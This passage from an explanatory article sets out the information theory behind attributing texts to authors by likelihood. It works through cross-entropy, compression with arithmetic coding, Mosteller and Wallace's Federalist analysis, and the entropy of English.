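# Cross-entropy between writers and the attribution of texts by likelihood

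## What does it mean to attribute a text by likelihood?

Authorship attribution is the task of working out who wrote a text from its language. The investigator starts with a text of unknown authorship, a set of candidate authors, and a sample of each candidate's known writing. Literary historians do this with anonymous works, and forensic linguists with threats and disputed emails.

To attribute a text by likelihood, an investigator fits a language model to each candidate's known writings and attributes the questioned document to the candidate whose model gives it the highest probability. A language model is any procedure that assigns a probability to a stretch of text. Huang, Murakami and Grieve (2025), in *Attributing authorship via the perplexity of authorial language models*, applied this rule with one neural network per candidate, on benchmark collections of 13 to 62 candidates. *Inference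 through innovation processes tested in the authorship attribution task* (2023) defines the rule as choosing the author A who maximises P(T | A), the probability of the text T given A, and treats the questioned document as a continuation of the candidate's collected writings.

P_A is the true distribution of author A's writing, the probabilities with which A chooses one word or another. Nobody can observe P_A, so the investigator estimates it with an author model, Q_A, obtained by fitting a model to A's known writings or by conditioning a model on them.

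### Closed lists, open lists and verification

The task comes in several versions, and the likelihood rule suits some better than others. *Authorship Attribution* (Juola, 2008) separates the closed-class problem, in which one of the listed candidates certainly wrote the text, from the much harder open-class problem, in which the true author may not be listed. It counts profiling, which infers traits such as an author's native language, as a further problem. Authorship verification has a single candidate, and *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) defines the task as a yes-or-no decision on whether that person wrote the text.

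The rule applies directly to a closed list of candidates. On an open list, it always yields a candidate, even when the true author is absent and every model fits badly. In verification, a single likelihood is no use, because any long text is extremely improbable under any model, including a model of its author. It must be compared with a second probability, so forensic practice uses a likelihood ratio. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) defines this ratio as the probability of the evidence if the candidate wrote the document, divided by its probability if the candidate did not.

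The denominator is hard to estimate because "somebody else" is not a writer whose works one can collect. LambdaG, the verification method of *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), uses a group of reference models instead. For each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark), it divides the candidate model's probability by each reference model's, takes the logarithm of each ratio, and averages the logarithms. It then adds up these averages across the text.

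Success at one version of the task may not carry over to another. *AuthBench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, treats attribution as a search for other texts by the same author in a large collection, and verification as a decision on whether two texts share an author. It evaluated 47 neural models and three simpler baselines. The best model at search placed a text by the right author among its first five results for about 26 per cent of queries. A different model was best at verification, with an equal error rate (the error rate when false acceptances and false rejections are equally common) of 7.6 per cent. These evaluations did not test the likelihood rule itself, but they are a reason to check which task a reported accuracy refers to.

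### The probability of a whole text

No one can estimate the probability of a 1,000-word letter by counting how often the letter has occurred before. A language model gets around this by breaking the text into steps. By the chain rule of probability, which Jeong and Rockova (2025), in *From Small to Large Language Models*, set out for exactly this purpose, the probability of a sequence is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end:

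Q(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = Q(x₁) · Q(x₂ | x₁) · … · Q(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The rule is exact, so any approximation comes from how a model estimates the factors. An n-gram model, for example, estimates each factor from only a small, fixed number of preceding tokens.

Models of this kind predate the computers that now run them. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon described a written language as a source that chooses symbols one after another, with probabilities that depend on the preceding choices. He imitated English by hand, first producing text in which each letter depends on the one before. He opened a book at random and noted a letter, then opened it at another page, read until he met that letter again, and wrote down the letter that followed. The same procedure with whole words produced a run that is nearly a sentence: "attack on an English writer that the character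 of this".

Multiplying many small probabilities soon produces a number too small for ordinary double-precision arithmetic, which cannot represent positive numbers below about 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴. If a model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 1/256, for example, the text has probability 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰. Taking logarithms solves the problem by turning the product into a sum, and it preserves the ranking of candidates because the logarithm is an increasing function. The surprisal of a token, measured in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits. A token with probability zero has infinite surprisal, so a single such token would exclude a candidate. Total surprisal is also, up to a small constant, the text's code length, which is the number of bits that arithmetic coding needs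 to store the text with that model.

### Two writers and three words

In an invented example, two writers, A and B, join clauses only with "and", "but" or "while". Each choice is independent of the previous ones. For now, the author models are perfect, so Q_A equals P_A and Q_B equals P_B.

| Word | Probability under A | Probability under B | Surprisal under A | Surprisal under B | Evidence for A |
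|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| and | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 bit | 2 bits | +1 bit |
| but | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| while | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 bits | 1 bit | −1 bit |

Suppose the questioned document contains the sequence "and, and, while". Its probability is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16 (4 bits) under A and 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/32 (5 bits) under B. The sequence is twice as probable under A, so under the likelihood rule, we attribute the document to A.

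The last column holds the log-likelihood ratio of each word, which is the logarithm of A's probability divided by B's, or B's surprisal minus A's. The sum of these ratios over a text is the number of "and"s minus the number of "while"s. The word "but" adds nothing to the sum because both writers use it equally often. Huang and colleagues compute the same difference (with the opposite sign) for every token of a questioned document, so an analyst can mark the words that an attribution depends on.

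### Entropy, cross-entropy and divergence

The figures so far belong to one particular sequence. To compare the writers themselves one needs averages over everything they might write. The entropy of a source is its average surprisal under its own true distribution:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

For writer A this is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits per word. Shannon derived the formula from three requirements for a measure of uncertainty. The measure should vary continuously with the probabilities, grow with the number of options when all are equally likely, and stay the same when one choice is split into two successive ones. He proved that only this formula, up to a choice of unit, meets all three. We can check the third on A, who first chooses between "and" and something else (an even choice, worth 1 bit) and then, half the time, chooses between "but" and "while" (another bit), which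 gives 1 + 1/2 × 1 = 1.5 bits.

Cross-entropy is the average surprisal of one source's text under a model that may be wrong:

H(P,Q) = −Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x)

The words still occur with the frequencies of P, but Q sets their cost. A's text under B's model costs 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 1 = 1.75 bits per word. The excess over A's entropy, here 0.25 bits, is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

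Splitting log₂ Q(x) into log₂ P(x) minus log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)] inside the cross-entropy gives the identity on which most of the theory depends:

H(P,Q) = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

The first term is the writer's unpredictability and would remain under a perfect model. The second is the extra average surprisal from using the wrong model, and it is never negative. The natural logarithm of any positive number z is at most z − 1, so the sum of P(x) ln [Q(x)/P(x)] is at most the sum of Q(x) − P(x), which is at most zero. Reversing the sign shows that the second term is at least zero. Over the long run, then, no model can give A's writing a lower average surprisal than A's true distribution does. This justifies the likelihood rule, but the guarantee applies to P_A, and the investigator has only the estimate Q_A. If Q_A is fitted to few known writings, it may be so inaccurate that a rival's model predicts A's text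 better.

In the toy case, A's model beats B's on A's writing by an average of 0.25 bits per word. This average is called the margin. "And, and, while" gave 1 bit over three words, or 0.33 per word, which is somewhat above average by chance. Shannon showed that such chance variation evens out in long texts from a statistically homogeneous source, where the surprisal per symbol under the true distribution is very near the entropy with probability close to one. Real authors are only partly homogeneous, because they change subject and genre.

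Many papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token. It can be read as the number of equally likely options that would be as hard to predict. The three-word sequence has a perplexity of 2^(4/3), about 2.5, under A and 2^(5/3), about 3.2, under B. Since every candidate's model scores the same text, the candidate with the lowest perplexity also has the lowest cross-entropy on that text and the highest likelihood, provided the models split the text into the same tokens.

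### From likelihood to odds

A likelihood is the probability of the text given the author. The question an investigator wants answered runs the other way, from the text to the author, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(A | text) / P(B | text) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [Q_A(text) / Q_B(text)]

The posterior odds are the prior odds, which express what one believed before examining the language, times the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If A and B were equally plausible beforehand, the three words make the odds 2 to 1 for A, a probability of two thirds. If archival evidence already favoured B by 8 to 1, the prior contributes −3 bits and the text +1, which sum to −2 bits, or odds of 4 to 1 for B.

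The likelihood rule therefore chooses the same candidate as Bayes' rule with equal priors, but discards the posterior probability. That probability matters more as the list of candidates grows. Suppose there is a third candidate, C, who uses the three words equally often and so gives the sequence a probability of 1/27. A still has the highest likelihood, but with equal priors A's posterior probability is now only about 48 per cent, so it is slightly more likely than not that somebody else wrote the text.

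### The disputed *Federalist* papers

The best-known calculation of this kind predates neural language models by decades. In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison anonymously published a series of newspaper essays urging New York to ratify the United States Constitution. The authorship of twelve was later disputed between Hamilton and Madison. The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace analyzed the disputed essays in *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (1963) and published a full-length book on them the following year. The two styles are hard to tell apart by eye. In the undisputed papers, Hamilton's sentences average 34.55 words and Madison's average 34.59.

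Mosteller and Wallace modelled how often each man used particular words, without regard to their order. In their example, Hamilton uses "also" 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times, and the word occurs four times in a paper of 2,000 words. Under a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events, the probability of four occurrences is 0.00158 for Hamilton and 0.0153 for Madison, so the count favours Madison by about 10 to 1, or 3.3 bits. A reader who began at 999 to 1 for Hamilton would still favour him by about 100 to 1. One word is seldom enough to settle who wrote a paper, but the evidence from many roughly independent words can be combined by adding the logarithms of their likelihood ratios.

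The final analysis used 30 words chosen from 165, most of them function words such as "upon", "by" and "to", whose frequency depends little on the topic. "War" was unsuitable because its frequency varied with the subject. The known writings came to about 94,000 words by Hamilton and 114,000 by Madison, but rare words still had small counts: "also" occurred 26 times in Hamilton's and 80 times in Madison's. Mosteller and Wallace had picked words partly because their rates differed greatly between the two writers, and some of that difference was bound to be chance. They therefore moved the two rates for "also" closer together before using them, from about 0.28 and 0.70 per thousand words to 0.31 and 0.67.

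The analysis attributed all twelve disputed papers to Madison. In one representative setting, the natural log odds in his favor ranged from 5.8 for No. 55 (8.4 bits) to 21.9 for No. 51 (31.6 bits). These figures changed little with the prior assumptions about word rates but a great deal with the distribution used for the word counts. They were computed with the negative binomial, which allows a writer's rate to vary from one piece to the next. Replacing it with the Poisson distribution raised the figure for No. 51 to 33.4, multiplying the odds by about 100,000, though both distributions favored Madison.

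Historical research had also been pointing to Madison, and almost all the many later statistical studies agree, although Juola notes that scholars have sharply criticised both the original study and the later ones. The case is also unusually easy, because there are two candidates and both left plenty of undisputed writing from the same years, on the same topic and in the same genre.

Mosteller and Wallace did not believe their largest odds. They reduced the log odds by roughly 15 per cent to account for how they had estimated the rates, and by another 9 per cent because words do not occur independently, which gave 80 to 1 for No. 55 and 800 to 1 for No. 56. They also allowed for "outrageous events", such as a blunder in the calculations or one man heavily revising the other's draft, and thought that because of these even odds of thousands to one might be somewhat extreme.

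Barlow and colleagues point out that a likelihood ratio from an imperfect model may rank cases correctly even when its size cannot be read as odds. A correct ranking is enough to pick one name from a closed list, but a court that has to weigh the ratio against other evidence also needs its size to be meaningful. Analysts usually correct the size by calibration. They score many pairs of texts whose authorship is certain, find the shift and scaling that best match the scores to the truth, and apply both to the case in hand. The pairs should resemble the case, but suitable texts are scarce for something like a threatening letter. Barlow and colleagues instead tried to correct LambdaG's scores directly for length and repetition, without calibration data. Across fifteen corpora, the better of their corrections beat the usual method in about 45 per cent of tests.

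## Why is predicting a text the same as compressing it?

A lossless compressor turns a text into a string of bits from which a decompressor can restore the text exactly. No compressor can shorten every text, because there are fewer short strings than long ones. A compressor saves space only by storing likely texts in few bits and unlikely texts in many, so it needs an estimate of which texts are likely, which a language model provides. An investigator can use this for attribution by compressing the questioned document once with A's model and once with B's. The difference between the two code lengths is the log-likelihood ratio, to within two bits.

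### Every code implies a probability distribution

Suppose we store the three words of the toy example as bits, with 0 for "and", 10 for "but" and 11 for "while". This code is prefix-free, which means that no codeword is the beginning of another. A reader can therefore split the string 0011 into 0, 0 and 11 without separators and recover "and, and, while".

Short codewords are scarce in such a code. Once "and" has the codeword 0, every other codeword must begin with 1. The Kraft inequality puts a number on this scarcity. If ℓ(x) is the length in bits of the codeword for x, then in any prefix-free code

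Σ 2^(−ℓ(x)) ≤ 1

Repeated tosses of a fair coin, with 0 written for heads and 1 for tails, show why. The tosses begin with a given codeword of length ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). They cannot begin with two different codewords, because one would then be the beginning of the other. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. In the example, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to exactly 1.

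Those three numbers are also the probabilities with which writer A uses the three words. Any prefix-free code implies a language model, which gives each text x the probability Q(x) = 2^(−ℓ(x)) and may leave a little probability that belongs to no text. Taking logarithms gives ℓ(x) = −log₂ Q(x), so the length of each codeword is the surprisal of x under that model.

Conversely, any whole-number lengths that satisfy the inequality belong to some prefix-free code. One way to build it is to go through the items from the shortest length to the longest, giving each a stretch of the line from 0 to 1, of width 2^(−ℓ), that starts where the previous stretch ended. Every stretch then begins at a multiple of its own width, so it contains exactly the numbers that start with a certain ℓ binary digits. Those digits are the codeword. "And", "but" and "while" receive the stretches from 0 to 1/2, from 1/2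 to 3/4 and from 3/4 to 1, so their codewords are again 0, 10 and 11. The ideal codeword for an item of probability Q(x) is therefore −log₂ Q(x) bits long. If that is not a whole number, rounding up adds less than one bit and can only make the sum in the inequality smaller.

### Shannon's limit

Shannon's 1948 source coding theorem establishes that the average length of any prefix-free code for texts from a source P is at least the entropy H(P). A code with the implied distribution Q has an average length of −Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x), the cross-entropy H(P,Q), which is never smaller than H(P). The earlier proof of this needs only that the values of Q add up to no more than 1, which the Kraft inequality guarantees. A code built from the true distribution P, with its lengths rounded up to whole bits, has an average length within one bit of H(P).

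A code built for the wrong writer wastes space. B's ideal code represents "while" as 0, "and" as 10 and "but" as 11. A's writing takes up 0.25 bits per word more in this code than in A's own, and this extra storage is the KL divergence between the two writers.

The lower limit on compressed length applies only to the average across texts. A code designed around one particular document could store that document in a single bit. A short compressed file is therefore evidence of authorship only if the investigator built the author models without using the questioned document.

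Rounding is a more practical problem. Huffman coding, a common technique, gives each symbol its own codeword with a whole number of bits. This loses nothing for A and B, whose probabilities are all powers of 1/2. Writer C, who uses the three words equally often, has an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits per word, but the best word-by-word code has lengths 1, 2 and 2 and averages 1.667. The loss of 0.08 bits per word adds up to about 82 bits over 1,000 words. That is more than twice the 31.6 bits by which Mosteller and Wallace's representative analysis favoured Madison for No. 51, the clearest of the disputed *Federalist* papers. An investigator who compared file sizes from such a code could attribute a text to the wrong person because of rounding alone.

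### Arithmetic coding, step by step

Arithmetic coding avoids the problem by giving the whole text a single codeword. Richard Pasco and Jorma Rissanen each introduced the method in 1976, and it has become the standard way to turn a predictive model into a compressor.

The encoder starts with the interval [0, 1), the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1. It divides this interval among the possible first words, in alphabetical order, and gives each word a share equal to its probability. It then keeps the share of the word that actually occurs, divides that share among the possible second words in the same way, and continues to the end of the text.

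A's model assigns [0, 1/2) to "and", [1/2, 3/4) to "but" and [3/4, 1) to "while". B's model assigns them [0, 1/4), [1/4, 1/2) and [1/2, 1), respectively. The sequence "and, and, while" shrinks the interval as follows.

| Word encoded | Interval under A | Interval under B |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | [0, 1) | [0, 1) |
| and | [0, 1/2) | [0, 1/4) |
| and | [0, 1/4) | [0, 1/16) |
| while | [3/16, 4/16) | [1/32, 2/32) |

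At each step the encoder multiplies the interval's width by the probability of the word, so the final width is the probability of the whole sequence, 1/16 under A and 1/32 under B. The encoder then finds the shortest string of binary digits for which every number that begins with them lies in the final interval. The numbers that begin with 0.0011 in binary run from 3/16 up to 4/16, so A's codeword is 0011. Those that begin with 0.00001 run from 1/32 up to 2/32, so B's codeword is 00001. The codewords are 4 and 5 bits long, which are the total surprisals of the sequence under A and B. The difference of 1 bit is the log-likelihood ratio in A's favour.

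The decoder repeats the same divisions. It receives 0011, which stands for 3/16, and it has A's model. Since 3/16 lies in [0, 1/2), the first word is "and". The decoder divides [0, 1/2) in A's proportions and finds 3/16 in [0, 1/4), so the second word is also "and". It then divides [0, 1/4) into [0, 1/8) for "and", [1/8, 3/16) for "but" and [3/16, 1/4) for "while", so the third word is "while". To mark where the text ends, either the sender announces the number of words or the vocabulary includes an end-of-text symbol with its own probability.

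A decoder with B's model would read the same four bits as "and, while, while". The encoder and decoder must therefore use the same model, which is why model size matters when researchers report compression rates.

In the toy example the proportions stay the same at every step. With a real language model, the encoder recomputes them after each token from all the preceding tokens, and the decoder can do the same because it has already recovered those tokens. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) identifies this ability to follow probabilities that change with context as the advantage of arithmetic coding over Huffman coding. *Language Modeling is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example with the string "AIXI", using a model in which "I" has a probability of 0.3 at the start but 0.6 after an "A". The final interval runs from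 about 0.322 to 0.341, and the codeword, 0101010, takes 7 bits, compared with 32 bits in ordinary storage.

### Why the overhead is at most two bits

The width of the "AIXI" interval corresponds to a surprisal of about 5.7 bits, so the 7-bit codeword is about 1.3 bits longer than the ideal. Such overhead arises whenever the final interval does not line up with the binary grid, and it never exceeds a fixed number of bits.

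The width w of the final interval is the model's probability for the whole text. Let ℓ be −log₂ w, rounded up to a whole number, plus 1. Strings of ℓ bits divide the line from 0 to 1 into cells of width 2^(−ℓ), each at most half as wide as the interval. The cell that contains the interval's midpoint therefore fits inside the interval, so its ℓ bits are a valid codeword. Rounding up adds less than one bit and the extra bit adds one, so the code length is less than −log₂ w + 2. It is also at least −log₂ w, because a cell that fits inside the interval is no wider than the interval.

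For example, writer C's model gives "and, and, while" the interval [2/27, 3/27) and a surprisal of 4.75 bits. No five-bit cell fits inside the interval, but the six-bit cell 000101 does, so the overhead is 1.25 bits.

The ceiling is the same for three words and for a novel, because the encoder rounds only once, at the end of the text. The average code length over texts from a source P therefore lies between the cross-entropy and the cross-entropy plus 2 bits. *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) states the bound in this form. Real computers work with finite precision, which lengthens the code further, but Delétang and colleagues consider the increase negligible for 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic.

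Attribution depends on the difference between two such code lengths. Each includes an overhead of between 0 and 2 bits, so the code length under B minus the code length under A equals the log-likelihood ratio with an error of less than 2 bits in either direction. Computers also store files in whole bytes of 8 bits, and padding the last byte can raise the error to nearly 9 bits. This hardly matters when two author models differ by hundreds of bits on a long document, but it hides the difference for "and, and, while", whose 4-bit and 5-bit codewords both fill one byte. An investigator who has a language model has no reason to write the files, since adding up the surprisals gives the same answer without the rounding.

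### From compressor to predictor

Conversely, the Kraft inequality shows that any prefix-free compressor is also a model of whole texts, in which a text stored in ℓ bits has probability 2^(−ℓ). Getting next-token predictions from the compressor is harder.

On this subject, researchers now usually cite a study by Delétang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, which tried turning predictors into compressors and compressors into predictors. For the first conversion, they attached an arithmetic coder to two families of large language models, Meta's Llama 2 and DeepMind's Chinchilla. The test text was enwik9, the first billion bytes of a copy of English Wikipedia from March 2006. The largest Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), reduced it to 8.3 per cent of its size, and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters reduced it to 8.9 per cent. The common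 compression program gzip reduced it to 32.3 per cent, and the stronger LZMA2 to 23.0 per cent. The language models compressed the text more even though they saw it only in pieces of 2,048 bytes. On the same pieces, gzip's result worsened to 48.1 per cent.

These rates leave out the size of the model, which the recipient needs to decode the text. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla 70B occupies 140 gigabytes, so including it brings the compressed gigabyte to 14,008 per cent of its original size. With model size included, the best rate was 17.7 per cent, from a small network of 3.2 million parameters that Delétang and colleagues had trained on the first tenth of the test text. The large models' rates are probably also a little too low, because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia and because the coder used only the 100 likeliest tokens at each step. Their probabilities were rescaled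 to add up to 1, which slightly understates the number of bits each token needs.

To turn a compressor into a predictor, Delétang and colleagues compressed the text so far, then compressed it again with each possible next symbol attached. If ℓ(x) is the compressed length of the text x, and ℓ(xb) its length with the symbol b added, the prediction for b is

Q(b | x) = 2^(ℓ(x) − ℓ(xb))

A compressor can predict text if each possible next symbol is given a probability based on how much it lengthens the compressed file. A symbol that adds 1 bit gets a probability of 1/2, and one that adds 3 bits gets 1/8. In "Language Modeling Is Compression", Delétang et al. gave gzip nearly 2,000 bytes of an article on the House of Lords and drew continuations from these probabilities. The result was close to a random jumble of letters, whereas the language model Chinchilla produced grammatical sentences about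 peers. One reason they give is that gzip saves space by recognising whole strings it has stored before. Testing one character at a time misses this saving, which appears only when the string is complete.

### The equivalence theorem of Mazor, Morgan and Pass

In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) point out more generally that a predictor built one step at a time makes a new error at every token. Consider a source that produces 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. File lengths are whole numbers of bits, so the ratio between the two predictions must be a power of 2. The nearest available pair is 2/3 and 1/3, which adds 0.014 bits per symbol, or 140 bits over 10,000 symbols, and the excess grows in proportion to the length of the text.

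Their own construction starts from whole texts and works for compressors that are order-preserving, or monotone. With such a compressor, sorting the compressed files alphabetically (0 before 1) also puts the original texts in alphabetical order. Arithmetic coding has this property because it lays out the intervals in alphabetical order. With A's model, for instance, "and, and, while" has the codeword 0011 and "and, but, and", which comes later alphabetically, has the later codeword 0100.

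The theorem applies to efficient predictors and compressors, meaning those whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. If a next-token predictor's average total surprisal on whole texts is within δ bits of the source's entropy, arithmetic coding turns it into an order-preserving compressor whose average compressed length is within δ + 2 bits of the entropy. Conversely, an order-preserving compressor within δ bits of the entropy yields a predictor that is also within δ bits. These are totals for a whole text, so the 2-bit gap does not grow with length.

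We can turn a compressor into a predictor using the coin tosses that proved the Kraft inequality. If we feed random bits to the decompressor, a text with a codeword of ℓ bits comes out with probability at least 2^(−ℓ), so its surprisal under this random process is at most ℓ. To predict the next token, we need the combined probability of all texts that share a given beginning, which are far too many to list. But these texts are adjacent in alphabetical order, so the bit strings that decode to them also form one unbroken block. A binary search, which halves the range at every step, finds the two ends of the block, and the size of the block gives the probability.

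We can check this on A's code. Three words need at most six bits, so we consider the 64 six-bit strings. The 16 strings from 000000 to 001111 decode to texts that begin "and, and", and the 4 from 001100 to 001111 decode to "and, and, while". The predicted probability of "while" after "and, and" is thus 4/16, or 1/4, as it should be.

Without the order, the equivalence fails if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, and a proof would settle the P versus NP problem, but most experts believe they exist, and modern cryptography depends on them. If they exist, so do pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one.

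Mazor and colleagues use a generator to build a source that is easy to compress and hard to predict. Each text consists of the generator's output, 2n bits long, followed by the n-bit seed. The compressor keeps only the seed, because the decompressor can recompute the output from it. This reduces 3n bits to n, which is exactly the source's entropy. A next-bit predictor reads from left to right, so it reaches the output before the seed. No efficient predictor can distinguish that output from coin tosses, so its surprisal is about 1 bit for each bit of output. With a 1,000-bit seed, the compressed file is 1,000 bits long, while the predictor's total surprisal is nearly 2,000 bits or more. The theorem concerns the limit of long seeds, where the predictor's surprisal exceeds the compressed length by at least (1 − ε)n bits for any fixed ε above zero. Mazor and colleagues also prove that if one-way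 functions do not exist (in a slightly weakened sense), any efficient compressor yields an approximately equally good predictor, ordered or not.

Mazor and colleagues offer the result as an explanation of why predictors made from compressors have performed so poorly. They also mention a simpler explanation, which is that modern language models use far more computing power than ordinary compression programs. For gzip in particular, the two explanations are hard to separate.

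### What file sizes reveal about authorship

The negative half of the theorem doesn't affect attribution by file size, which needs only one probability for the whole document under each candidate, not a prediction of each next token. The Kraft inequality guarantees such a probability for every prefix-free compressor. The coin-toss distribution exists even for a compressor that scrambles the order. In the pseudorandom example, the short file does correspond to a high probability for the whole text, and only the token-by-token probabilities are out of reach. Ranking candidates by file size is therefore always a ranking by likelihood, under whatever models the compressors imply.

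An investigator who uses a general compressor may lose the word-by-word breakdown of the evidence that an explicit language model provides, because the compressor supplies only the total. One can record how much the file grows as the text gets longer, but whole-number lengths and delayed savings distort those increments, as they did in the gzip experiment. This is a practical drawback in forensic work, where an expert has to explain the result to a court.

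The implied models may also be bad. Investigators have attributed texts with gzip and similar programs, whose implied models of English are far cruder than a neural network's. These programs also usually add a header to each file, and Delétang and colleagues note that it can be larger than the compressed data when the input is short. A fixed header does not affect the comparison if every candidate's file contains the same one, because it cancels in the subtraction. It would bias a comparison between candidates whose files came from different programs.

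### How many bits does English need?

Shannon made the first estimate of the entropy of English in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He had people read a passage and guess the next letter, and used their success to bound the entropy. This guessing is a form of compression, because a second person who guessed in exactly the same way could restore the text from the number of guesses each letter took. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) summarises Shannon's result as about 1 bit per letter. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space could carry almost 4.8 bits per character, so about 80 per cent of printed English is redundant.

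To compare language models that split text into different tokens, *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the total surprisal of a text by its number of characters. In unaccented English, each character takes up one byte, or 8 bits, so compressing a text to 10 per cent of its original size takes 0.8 bits per character.

| Predictor or program | Text | Bits per character | Size of trained model counted? | Source |
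|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 70B | Wikipedia, 1 GB | 0.66 | no | Delétang and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Wikipedia, 1 GB | 0.80 | no | Zhang and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Shakespeare's works | 1.32 | no | Zhang and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 925 stories from Reddit | about 0.9 to 1.2 | no | Zhong and colleagues |

The last row shows a range because Zhong and colleagues measured 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token and converted this to bits per character by assuming three to four characters per token. If tokens averaged five characters, the result would be about 0.74 bits per character.

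In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) studied how the number of bits needed to encode a character depends on the amount of preceding text. They used four open models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters and again did not count the size of the models. After 100 characters of context, the number of bits per character for ordinary web pages lay within Shannon's bounds. Shannon had read his data as levelling off at about that point, but the models' figures were still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters. Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters of context and differed noticeably below 100. Poems needed considerably more bits per character than web pages or Wikipedia articles, and their figures did seem to level off.

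English therefore has no single rate, and comparing the rates of two documents reveals little about who wrote either. Attribution compares the code lengths of the same document under different models, which removes the effect of a difficult genre. Fitting a model to its source lowers the rate. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compress text written by other language models. Adding small sets of extra weights, trained on particular domains, roughly halved the compressed size. An author model relies on the same effect, although domains differ in subject matter as well as style.

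A measured code length is an upper bound on the entropy only if the model has not already seen the text. This condition may not hold for the most striking recent figure, 0.918 bits per character for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) reached it by combining a language model of 135 million parameters with several small predictors that learn during compression. The book is all over the internet, so the model may well have seen it in training. The figure also leaves out about 500 megabytes of model weights, more than 3,000 times the size of the book.

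Neither objection applies to programs that learn only from the file they are compressing, since the receiver needs no trained model. According to *StateSMix* (2026), the widely used program xz needs 1.99 bits per character on the first 100 million bytes of the Wikipedia text. CMIX, which blends thousands of small models with neural networks, needs 1.17. Such programs do worse on short texts, which give them little to learn from. In Tacconelli's test, CMIX needed 1.63 bits per character for *Alice*.

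In principle, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the bits that describe a model belong in the total, though they become negligible when the model compresses a very large amount of text. A single questioned document is never that large, but if all the author models take the same number of bits to describe, those bits cancel when an investigator subtracts one total from another. The investigator needs to count them separately, as the minimum description length principle does, only when the models differ in size.

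## In what sense is cross-entropy a distance between writers?

An investigator attributes a document by comparing its code lengths under several author models. The average code length over everything a writer might write is the cross-entropy, which measures how far that writer is from each of the others. Researchers have used these averages to draw maps and family trees of authors. Cross-entropy lacks most of the properties of an ordinary distance, but attribution doesn't require them because it depends only on the difference between two cross-entropies for the same text.

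### A writer as a source of text

The theory represents a writer as P_A, a probability distribution over all the texts the writer might produce. *Inference through innovation processes tested in the authorship attribution task* describes an author as a stochastic source, a random process that emits one character after another.

This description assumes that a single source produced both A's known writings and the questioned document. Most of the theory also assumes that the source is stationary, meaning that the probability of a phrase does not depend on its position in the text or on the year A wrote it. A writer whose sentences grow shorter over a thirty-year career violates this assumption.

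Investigators also need the averages in one long text to approach the averages over all of A's texts, which happens only if the source is ergodic. For example, a novelist might toss a coin before starting each book, and set the story at sea if it lands heads and in London if it lands tails. Even an endless sea story would not show how often this novelist uses the word "ship" on average across all books. *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?* (2017) states the general theorem that any stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones. *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) proposes that texts are an extreme case, because writers invent facts at random as they write and refer back to them later. For example, a heroine's name is hard to predict on page 1 and easy on page 200, and the next novel has a different heroine.

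Writers also change their style to suit their readers. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) therefore represents each author as a mixture of several styles, each consistent in itself. Suppose that A, in the toy example, writes essays with the same proportions as before (1/2 "and", 1/4 "but", 1/4 "while") but writes letters with B's proportions. A model fitted only to A's essays needs 1.75 bits per word for A's letters, while B's model needs 1.5. The likelihood rule will therefore tend to attribute the letters to B, and longer letters will strengthen this wrong conclusion.

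### Where the comparison with distance breaks down

In mathematics, a distance, or metric, is zero from any point to itself and positive between different points. It is the same in both directions and satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route.

Cross-entropy fails the first requirement because the cross-entropy of A with himself is his entropy, 1.5 bits per word, not zero. *Guess who?* (2018), a study of computer-generated poetry in the style of particular authors, uses this quantity as a baseline. It compares random samples of one author's texts with each other to measure how similar the author's work is to itself.

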